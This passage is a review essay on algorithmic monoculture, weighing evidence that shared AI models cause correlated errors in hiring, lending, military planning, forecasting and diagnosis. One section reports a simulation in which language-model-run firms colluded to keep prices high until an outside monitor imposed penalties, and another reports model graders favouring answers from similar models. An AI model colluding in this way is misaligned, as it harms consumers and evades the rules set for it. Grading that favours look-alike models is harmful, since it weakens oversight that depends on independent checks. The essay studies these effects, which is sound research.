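Hedden and Raghavan's main answer to both concessions is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose quality had a standard deviation of 1, using estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared an ordinary one, but firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates hired the best people. With ten firms, averaging cuts the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16 for every firm. In a second simulation, in which firms learned about candidates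 over 200 rounds, firms that shared the ensemble again made the best hires and learned essentially as much as firms with separate algorithms.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it is practical to combine different managers' judgements and different firms' data in one algorithm. Someone would have to ask every hiring manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, each source may add too little to justify collecting both. They expect competition to help, since a firm can profit from finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

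Averaging also can't supply information that none of the models has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers splitting a single dataset and training a model on each part, so that the models err independently. But if a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and then every model may reject the group's qualified members. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Only more data solves this problem, and nobody has data on an unprecedented crisis.

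### From jobs to crises

When one candidate takes a job, another goes without, and the total stays the same. But one bank's failure doesn't save another, and it may weaken the banks that lent to it. The reply to the exclusion objection therefore offers no reassurance about joint failure. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that the reply has limits, noting that every film festival could give its acting prize to the same person, so a shared ranking would exclude more actors. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

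They do think the reply works for lending, because creditors have roughly a fixed amount to lend. That assumption is reasonable in an ordinary year, but in a crisis the amount can shrink, because lenders that all receive the same warning can all hold back their money.

Competition also works differently in a crisis. If every drug company gets the same list of promising compounds, each has a reason to avoid the top one, since only one company can patent it. But in a falling market, investors have more reason to sell quickly as others sell.

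The ensemble argument carries over better. Suppose 100 institutions have access to five models, each wrong on 10% of cases and independent of the others. Either each model advises 20 institutions, or all 100 follow the majority vote of the five. The table gives the chance that many institutions are wrong about the same case:

| Institutions wrong at once | Each model advises 20 | All follow the majority vote |
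|---|---|---|
| At least 20 | 41% | 0.9% |
| At least 40 | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| At least 60 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| At least 80 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| All 100 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

The majority vote makes it far more likely that all 100 institutions fail together. But a system that breaks down when 20 or 40 institutions fail is much safer with the vote, and one that breaks down at 60 is equally safe either way. Separate models are safer only if the system can survive 60 failures at once. A monoculture can therefore reduce systemic risk if the models in the vote are independent. Kohli's nine language models were far from independent, since their majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model.

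### One system to check and correct

When firms use separate algorithms, it can be hard to explain why a candidate wasn't hired. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C while Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 hires first, B isn't hired, and if Firm 2 hires first, C isn't. An auditor who examined either algorithm alone couldn't explain the result. If the firms share an algorithm, the result follows from one ranking. Hedden and Raghavan think this might make discrimination easier to detect and remove.

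A single system is also easier to repair. To correct a bias in 100 underwriters, a company has to retrain all of them, while one software update can correct it for every user. But a faulty update also reaches every user, as CrowdStrike's did.

So far, easier auditing is mostly a possibility. Bommasani and colleagues noted that 700 companies relied on the hiring software HireVue in 2021. Yet *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, published five years later, describes its data as the first to show real algorithmic results for the same applicant at several employers. Researchers rarely get access to such data. If outsiders can't examine a shared system, it has the risks of monoculture without the benefit of easier auditing.

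### Proposals for military staffs

Decision support could also do things people can't do alone. It can read more reports than any staff could, generate alternatives and show where a plan would fail. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose two such uses for the US military. They start from the Maven Smart System, which let a team of 20 do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003.

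One proposal would use software to help plan ammunition supply for artillery units. Planners now gather stock levels, forecasts and transport options by email, phone and chat, and the units' reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The software would continuously combine this information and keep a draft order ready for a commander to review. It would also produce delivery plans in minutes, much as parcel companies do. Units could use the time saved to react faster, or to "spend more time reviewing plans and exploring alternative options".

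The other proposal concerns air missions, which take 72 hours to plan. Staff must match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and they fix the list of targets 36 hours before the missions begin. Adding a target later can force more changes across the plan than staff can work through in the time left. Software could trace those changes and present options. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that, with its help, assigning aircraft to missions might take a few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18. They don't expect software to choose weapons and plan individual missions reliably, and would leave that to experienced staff.

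They also describe a danger that comes from variation. Different headquarters keep their own copies of target lists in spreadsheets and slides. If intelligence shows that a target should move to the no-strike list, a headquarters with an old copy may still attack it. Suppose ten headquarters each have a 2% chance of working from an old list. The chance that at least one does so is 18%, and one may be enough for a disaster. With a single shared list, the chance is 2%, although an error in that list would mislead all ten.

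Such a system could make it easier to challenge a plan. An officer might want to know whether the crews are qualified to use a substitute weapon, or which missiles a ship can still fire if half its launch cells fail. Today, finding out can mean contacting individual units. If the answer took seconds, the officer could check a doubt before deciding whether to raise it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't propose software that raises objections of its own.

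Neither system exists yet, so these benefits are forecasts. The main obstacle is that much of the necessary data sits in local files whose owners are reluctant to share it. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing twenty years ago, but there has been little progress on everyday matters such as ammunition stocks and pilots' qualifications.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that staff may stop checking information because they assume the system has already checked it, and that some AI tools report wrong answers with high confidence. Commanders who see how fast the software works may also cut the time and people available for difficult judgements, which would leave the force less able to cope when the software fails.

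## The case that the surrounding institution decides the outcome

Commanders who use fast planning software can still keep the same amount of time for difficult judgements, and two armed forces with the same software could make different choices about this. People who hold the third position think such choices decide whether decision support makes a system fragile or resilient. The same model can spread errors or contain them, depending on what people delegate to it, which rules apply to its output and who may stop a decision.

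Australia's welfare department had long compared the earnings that people on benefits declared with tax records. If the two differed widely, an official examined the file, and officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the department began responding to these differences with automatic debt notices. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

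The department also relied heavily on averaging annual income across fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second half appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had correctly declared no income. An official with the person's payslips could have spotted the mistake. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it shows how much the outcome depends on whether an institution investigates a mismatch before demanding payment.

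### What people delegate

In programming contests, AI assistants seem to have made people's code more alike without making their solutions more alike. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs that 28,926 people published between 2019 and mid-2026 for 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from the same data.

Many of these programs contain a random seed, a number that lets other people reproduce the program's random steps. Almost any number works, but programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of seeded programs that used 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month. After the release, the share rose at least three times as fast and reached 91.9% in May 2026.

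To see whether solutions had converged too, Burtch measured the distance between programs in two ways. One compares the words in the code, and the other uses a model trained to find code that does similar things. A trial on 25 artificial programs confirmed that the two measures pick up different things:

| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different variable names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
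| Different methods, same variable names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

In the real contests, the average distance in wording was flat before ChatGPT and then fell by 0.0017 a month, from about 0.79 to 0.71 by mid-2026. The estimated change in approach was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Variable names, software libraries and routine steps such as loading data converged, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. The results were similar for contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers don't explain them.

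Burtch attributes the difference to delegation, with contestants choosing the algorithm but leaving the seed to the assistant, which fills in its usual number. This is an interpretation, because the data don't include what contestants asked for. There is also some evidence against it. Entries in contests with more AI-written comments were significantly closer in approach as well as in wording, though the effect on approach was only about half as large.

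If the explanation is right, it is less reassuring for doctors and loan officers than for programmers. A doctor who asks a program for a diagnosis is delegating the main judgement, not a detail like the seed. Burtch expects strategies to converge more when people don't care how a problem is solved or believe the model knows better.

Kaggle also gives people a reason to differ, since a contestant who copies everyone else is unlikely to win. Such incentives work less well on models than on people. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a colour. With no reason to match or differ, two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, while two copies of a model did so 58% of the time. When the instructions promised a reward for differing, agreement fell to 4% between people and 27%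 between copies of a model. For one model, agreement between copies didn't fall at all and stayed above 90%.

Similar programs may also fail together. Kaggle contestants see their scores on one set of data during the contest, but their final ranking depends on data they haven't seen. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that severe collective drops from the first score to the final one were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar programs. The typical contest with similar programs did no worse than the typical contest with varied ones. Most of the differences in similarity came from the contests' tasks, so AI may not have caused this pattern.

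### What happens after everyone agrees

Even when models agree on the main decision, the agreement may not last. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 30 days of a freight market. Each day, 50 companies had a language model rank three of 20 carriers to transport a load, and the load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room. When requests exceeded a carrier's capacity, it raised its price by a tenth of the percentage excess, so requests for three times its capacity (a 200% excess) raised the price by 20%. Carriers earned customer ratings as they completed loads.

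On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 models, depending on the run. The top three carriers together received 79% of first choices on average. Over the month, their share settled at 42%, compared with 18% when companies chose at random. In one run, the early favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum. Slower price rises delayed the favourite's decline but didn't prevent it, because a full carrier still had to turn loads away. Some of those loads went to unrated carriers, which could then earn ratings. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the companies' net gain.

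Telling each model how much capacity every carrier had left prevented most of the crowding onto the same carriers. It cut the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 29% and doubled the companies' net gain. Better ratings made no detectable difference, even when the models saw each carrier's true reliability. But reliability had no effect on deliveries in this simulation, so ratings may matter more in real markets.

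Ezaki and colleagues conclude that market design matters more than the choice of model, but their results are less clear-cut. When companies could choose from all 20 carriers, the top three received 43% of first choices if every company used GPT and 51% if every company used Gemini, but no more than 31% if every company used Claude. Switching everyone from GPT to Claude helped about as much as disclosing capacity. The market rules that limited the effects of agreement among the language models also failed when a fixed scoring formula made the choices instead. Only 23% of loads then found a carrier, compared with about 90% for the language models.

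The 50 companies also gave their models identical instructions apart from a stated priority, such as low cost. Real companies would differ more, and Ezaki and colleagues regard the agreement on the first day as an upper bound.

Rules made a larger difference in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which simulated pairs of competing companies run by language models. The models decided how much of each product to make, and could keep prices high by dividing the products between them. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement, but when a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The AI systems in both simulations acted without human approval, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a market run, which limits what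 the results show about decision support.

### Tight coupling

The idea that an institution's structure can turn a small error into a disaster is older than current AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, made it widely known. Perrow sorts systems by how tightly their parts are coupled and how complex their interactions are.

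In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists the signs: work can't wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and there are few spare supplies or staff. A university is loosely coupled, because another teacher can replace an absent one and the dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see.

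Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together. Staff could have handled any one easily, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

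*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow is too pessimistic because engineers can loosen the coupling between parts of a system. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. With decision support, the time between a recommendation and the action gives a similar margin. The simulated freight market had a different kind of margin because a company whose first choice was full had two more to try.

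Perrow's theory doesn't fit shared models exactly. The accidents he describes start when several different failures interact, while a shared model can make the same error everywhere at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that anyone who applies the theory to an AI system must first work out which interactions matter.

A closer comparison is the year 2000 problem, when many computers around the world shared a flaw in handling dates. Many failures followed, but they stayed isolated. Perrow credits extensive repairs and the fact that everyone was watching for trouble, but he also concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, so systems with the flaw could fail separately.

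### Who can stop a decision

Delay helps only if someone uses it to catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Software gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff also hear the caller's account and can look up the family's records. If the software predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

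A technical fault temporarily gave the software wrong data, so it scored some cases wrongly. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the episode didn't test how staff would respond to a disastrous failure. But it does show that people with their own information can stop some of a model's errors from becoming decisions.

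The organisation also has to accept the objection. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that an override holds only if the organisation has decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but managers under pressure to launch went ahead.

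### When the model changes the institution

This argument assumes that the institution stays the same when it adopts a model. Critics can reply that a model gives managers a reason to cut staff and shorten deadlines, which removes the protections that were supposed to contain the model's errors. On this view, it makes little sense to say that the institution decides the outcome, because the model helps change the institution.

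Robodebt supports the objection. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a minister proposed the scheme as a budget measure, and automatic notices were attractive because they required far less work from officials. Outside checks didn't make up for the loss of review by officials. Self-Employed Australia reproduces the commission's finding that the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and others did not hinder the scheme.

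The same thing can happen without software. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders and cut its property inspectors, and losses from fires and explosions rose. The trading profits more than covered the company's losses, so it had no reason to bring the inspectors back.

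Defenders of the third position can answer that managers could have made other choices. A bank can set a minimum review time before it buys a model, and a regulator can require one. Such rules can last for decades. Kroll and colleagues report that the US Navy has lost only one submarine covered by its hull-safety programme, the USS Scorpion. The navy had cut safety work from that submarine's overhaul to return it to service faster.

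The answer is only partly convincing. The navy could keep its rule because it didn't have to compete for customers, while banks face competitive pressure to remove reviewers, as Danielsson and Uthemann describe. If nearly every institution that adopts a model then cuts its checks, the third position predicts the same outcome as the first. The positions differ in practice only if enough institutions can resist that pressure, and there is little evidence on how many do.

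### What this position predicts

The first position predicts that joint failures become more common as more institutions adopt the same advice, and the second predicts that they become rarer. The third predicts that they will become more common in some institutions and rarer in others, even when all of them use the same model. If two groups of hospitals use the same diagnostic software, but only one has doctors record their own diagnosis first, that group should make fewer shared errors.

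This view also predicts that risk can change while the model stays the same. For example, if a bank halves the time its staff have to review each loan, joint errors should rise. Researchers could test this prediction by keeping trading models fixed and varying the rules on when funds must sell.

If the delegation argument is right, letting assistants choose the algorithm should make Kaggle contestants' solutions more alike, just as their seeds became more alike. If the solutions stayed varied, delegation alone would not explain what converges.

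The position would be hard to defend if joint errors depended mainly on which model people used, regardless of the rules around it. The freight simulation can't settle whether they do, because changing the model and changing the rules had effects of about the same size.

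## Do AI systems err together more than people do?

Adopting a shared model makes judgements less independent only if people judged independently before, and doctors or loan officers with the same training may not have. To show that decision support makes joint errors more common, researchers would have to find that AI systems err on the same cases more often than people do. Many studies compare AI systems with one another, but few also test people on those cases.

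### Shared failures in commercial AI services

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied services that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold between 2020 and 2022. The services recognised spoken commands, read emotions in faces, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. For each task, the researchers counted how often three competing services all got the same item wrong, using 11 datasets in total.

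On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the three services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7% of the commands. They failed together on 12.9%. In all 11 datasets, joint failures were more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

Improvements to individual services did little to reduce these joint failures. When a service improved, 27% of the errors it could have fixed were on items that both its competitors also got wrong, but only 10% of its actual improvements were on such items. Amazon's text service, for example, became more accurate overall and fixed 78 joint failures, but it created 78 new ones.

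### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for the same pattern. Accurate models agree mostly because they are right, so the researchers considered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, run by Stanford University, each question has three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. The 71 models did so 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, most questions have nine wrong options, and random picks would match 13% of the time. The 349 models on that leaderboard chose the same wrong option 42% of the time when both were wrong.

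Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A bank that buys models from two suppliers to get a second opinion might therefore get the same wrong answer from both, with no way of knowing it.

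Some of this agreement comes from bad questions. If the official answer is wrong, models that all give the right answer will appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the study traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

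Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy directly:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means that they agree only as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1. The formula comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared the errors of people with those of image-recognition programs. Goel and colleagues adapted it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

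Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models were more similar to one another. This matters for a common safeguard, in which a second model checks the first one's work. When the researchers had models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for those models' accuracy.

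Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt reached a more moderate conclusion in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025). They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the instructions. They too found that models were similar, but the models rarely all failed the same person, and changing the instructions made a single model's predictions vary. This is reassuring for someone who needs only one of 50 lenders to say yes, but less so about systemic risk, because a credit market could break down long before all 50 lenders made the same mistake.

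### How question difficulty changes the result

All these studies measure agreement against a baseline of independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Nikhil Garg co-wrote the study of the two leaderboards and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the theorem about competing employers, so both are now questioning a case they helped to build.

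The usual baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on any question. Real questions differ in difficulty, and this alone can make independent models fail together. Suppose two models take a test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Both answer every easy question correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each hard question right. On average, each model gets 90% of the test right, and they both fail on five questions. Under the baseline, they would both fail on only one.

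An analyst who knows only that each model fails 10% of the time would expect them to fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 question. Five joint failures look like strong evidence of monoculture, and the similarity formula gives 0.44. But a baseline that includes difficulty predicts exactly five, so the excess disappears. If a second pair of models with the same accuracy failed together on only four questions, the excess would become a shortfall:

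| Questions that both models fail | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from accuracy alone | 1 | 1 |
| Expected from accuracy and difficulty | 5 | 5 |

No one labels real test questions as easy or hard, so Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' answers. They use item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who vary in ability on questions that vary in difficulty. It gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

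P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. After fitting these numbers, they subtract each predicted probability from what the model actually did. If two models still tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same questions, they agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

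Jo and colleagues also account for tempting wrong answers by treating each answer option as a separate item. A wrong option that most models choose then counts as a difficult item rather than as evidence that the models are alike. On data from HELM and Hugging Face, this greatly reduced the correlations found with the earlier baselines. For some pairs of models, the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

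Question difficulty could account for much of the similarity between models at every level of accuracy. Goel and colleagues decided that difficulty wasn't important because their models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, but they were checking whether it explained why similarity rises with accuracy.

Toups and colleagues chose to leave difficulty out of their baseline because what is hard for a model may be easy for a person. Most or all of ten human labellers agreed on some of the faces that all three emotion-reading services misread. Toups and colleagues also calculated that difficulty could explain the joint failures only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average for the services. They consider these values extreme, though they accept that difficulty is part of the explanation.

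An analyst can also correct too much. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, however extreme, some baseline is flexible enough to make the models look independent. An analyst could therefore make any monoculture disappear by adding enough hidden features of the questions to the baseline. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which causes of agreement to treat as normal, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

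If 100 banks misjudge the same loan, they lose the same amount whether the loan was hard to judge or their models were alike, but the remedy depends on the cause. Buying a different model helps if the first one has a flaw that others lack, but not if any model would misjudge the loan. If loan officers would also have misjudged it, the AI hasn't added to the risk.

### Why a uniform set of models can look independent

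Estimating question difficulty from the models' own results can also hide their tendency to err together. Suppose ten copies of one model answer 100 questions, and all ten fail the same ten questions. An analyst using these results would rate those ten questions as impossible and the other 90 as trivial. The copies would then fail together exactly as often as that baseline predicts, so the measured excess of shared failures would be zero even though the models are identical.

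The analyst then adds ten unrelated models, which are also right 90% of the time but make errors scattered across the test. On the ten questions that the copies all get wrong, an average of 11 of the 20 models now fail, so the estimated chance of failure drops from 100% to 55%. At that rate, two independent models would both fail on about 30% of those questions. Any two copies still both fail on all of them, so the comparison now reveals the monoculture.

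Jo and colleagues showed this with real data. They trained 40 random forests, a type of prediction program, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. On their own, the 40 programs seemed almost uncorrelated. When the researchers added 17 programs of other types and then 25 artificial ones that made random errors, the random forests appeared strongly correlated. OpenAI's models on HELM also looked independent until the analysis included models from other companies.

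The low correlations on HELM therefore have two possible explanations. The models may be independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be so similar that their shared weaknesses look like difficult questions. Jo and colleagues can't tell which is true. In the more varied Hugging Face data, the models fall into two clusters that match who developed them more closely than their accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models.

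Questions with numerical answers provide separate evidence because they show whether models err in the same direction. If a question is merely hard, one model may guess too high and another too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 small, freely available models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. The models tended to be wrong in the same direction. All of them guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. Even without this tendency, the average errors of two different models on the same questions had a correlation of between 0.60 and 0.69.

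Averaging 30 answers from one model typically cut the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer, whereas 30 independent and unbiased answers would have cut it by at least 74%. After models of the same type revised their answers using one another's, the answers agreed much more closely but were hardly more accurate. Combining five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with using each separately, but no combination beat the best single model.

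Fortuna and Bertalanič don't claim to know the cause. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may have surprising answers that mislead both models and people in the same direction. The study didn't test any people.

### Forecasts from three companies

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to include people in the comparison. He took 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability that each event would happen. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen.

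Some of the events happened before the models finished training, so the models may have known the outcomes. The correlation was 0.78 after removing 154 questions on which all three models were very confident and right. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At that level, three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

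This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. An event that nobody could have foreseen makes everyone wrong in the same direction, even if their forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people choose every probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of

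(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

which is almost as high as the correlation between the models. The models forecast much better than someone guessing at random, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself show that they share a flaw. Human forecasters on Metaculus would have been surprised by many of the same events. Spiro took the human figure from older research and didn't calculate it for these 568 questions.

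He also examined whether the models' biases had spread to people. He compared the crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 on 179 questions that were open at both times. The crowd had moved towards the forecasts that the models later gave, but it had also moved towards the truth. After he corrected for this, each 10-percentage-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of 0.2 points towards the models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

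That result is weak evidence about whether such biases can spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second forecast was also made in early February 2023 or soon afterwards, about two months after ChatGPT's release, when people had had little time to start relying on it. And Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy a model, since the crowd was more accurate, with a squared-error score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

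Spiro then grouped the questions into five topics and compared where people and models overestimated most. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. He concludes that the models learned existing human biases from human writing. If so, forecasters who consult a model may find their own bias repeated by a source that seems independent.

But this correlation is fragile because it covers only five topics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It depends heavily on technology, where people and models both overestimated by 25 percentage points on 16 questions from before ChatGPT's release. Without that topic, the correlation falls to 0.55. After the release, the correlation across all five topics was −0.28, but that figure comes from only 60 questions, and the change could easily be due to chance.

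Newer models aren't all alike. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but removing it hurt the best combination of models more than removing any other model did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. An institution looking for a second opinion may therefore gain more from a slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes.

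### How often people err together

One of the few studies to measure people and models on the same cases found that the people's judgements were more alike. Toups and colleagues used 656 images of skin lesions for which a biopsy had shown whether the lesion was cancerous. Two AI models and two dermatologists each classified every image. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than their accuracy alone would predict, but the excess was larger for the dermatologists.

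The models failed together 8.2% more often than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5% less often than expected on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference between skin tones. Comparing only averages would make the models look like the safer pair and would miss that their errors were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin.

The results on these images also support the argument about difficulty. When both dermatologists were right, the two models failed together about as often as independent models would. They failed together more often than independent models would on images that at least one dermatologist got wrong. But two dermatologists and two models are too few to show how doctors or models differ in general.

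*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, with 40,762 physician diagnoses for 2,133 written cases. Physicians and models could each list up to five possible diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Combining physicians with models therefore gave better results than either group alone.

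The same figures show that physicians were more likely to err on cases that a model had also missed. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases that a model had missed. Some cases were hard for both, but physicians caught about a third of each model's misses. The five models were from 2024 or earlier, and more accurate ones might leave physicians fewer misses to catch.

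In another medical study, physicians also misdiagnosed almost all of the cases that every AI system got wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems put the wrong diagnosis first in eight cases. If their errors had been independent, fewer than two such cases would be expected, even if four of the systems had been wrong half the time. But in seven of the eight cases, every physician who responded was wrong too. The number of shared errors suggests a monoculture when compared with what independence predicts, but the systems added only one case to those that all the responding physicians got wrong.

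People and models can also make similar mistakes outside medicine. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on short problems about everyday situations, such as what happens to soup left on a table. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and wording, one small model's answers matched those of individual people about as closely as people matched one another. Different language models also made very similar errors. A model that reasons like a typical person may still make people's judgements less independent, because everyone who uses it will get the same typical answer.

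Experts who build their own models can also make similar errors, so a lack of independence among forecasters isn't peculiar to language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the forecasts of COVID-19 cases that many contributors sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Combining the forecasts cut the error by 34% compared with a simple baseline, while the best single model cut it by 33%. If the contributors' errors had been independent and unbiased, combining the forecasts would have cut the error by about 97%.

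Creative work provides the clearest evidence that models are more alike than people. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues quote, found that different language models responded to creative tasks much more similarly than different people did. But creative tasks have no wrong answers, and neither did the game in which Ballestero and colleagues had people and models name a city or a colour. These results show that models vary less than people when no answer is wrong. They don't establish that models make the same mistakes in a diagnosis or a credit decision.

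Most of the evidence from people and models judging the same cases with known answers comes from a few medical studies. They don't support a general claim that AI systems err together more than people do, but they don't rule it out either, because only the dermatology study compared how often two people failed together with how often two models did, and it had one pair of each.

### A study that would settle the question

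A better study would give the same cases to many people and many models, then compare how much two people, two models, or a person and a model err together. Each person would have to judge many cases. Many of the physicians in the data that Zöller and colleagues used had diagnosed only one or a few, which makes it hard to tell whether any two of them tend to err together.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains why human and AI errors must be compared on the same cases. Doctors make more mistakes when they are exhausted, while a language model may change its answer when someone reorders the information. Both can also fix on a first impression, but they may do so with different patients, so a list of typical human and AI errors can't show how often the two coincide.

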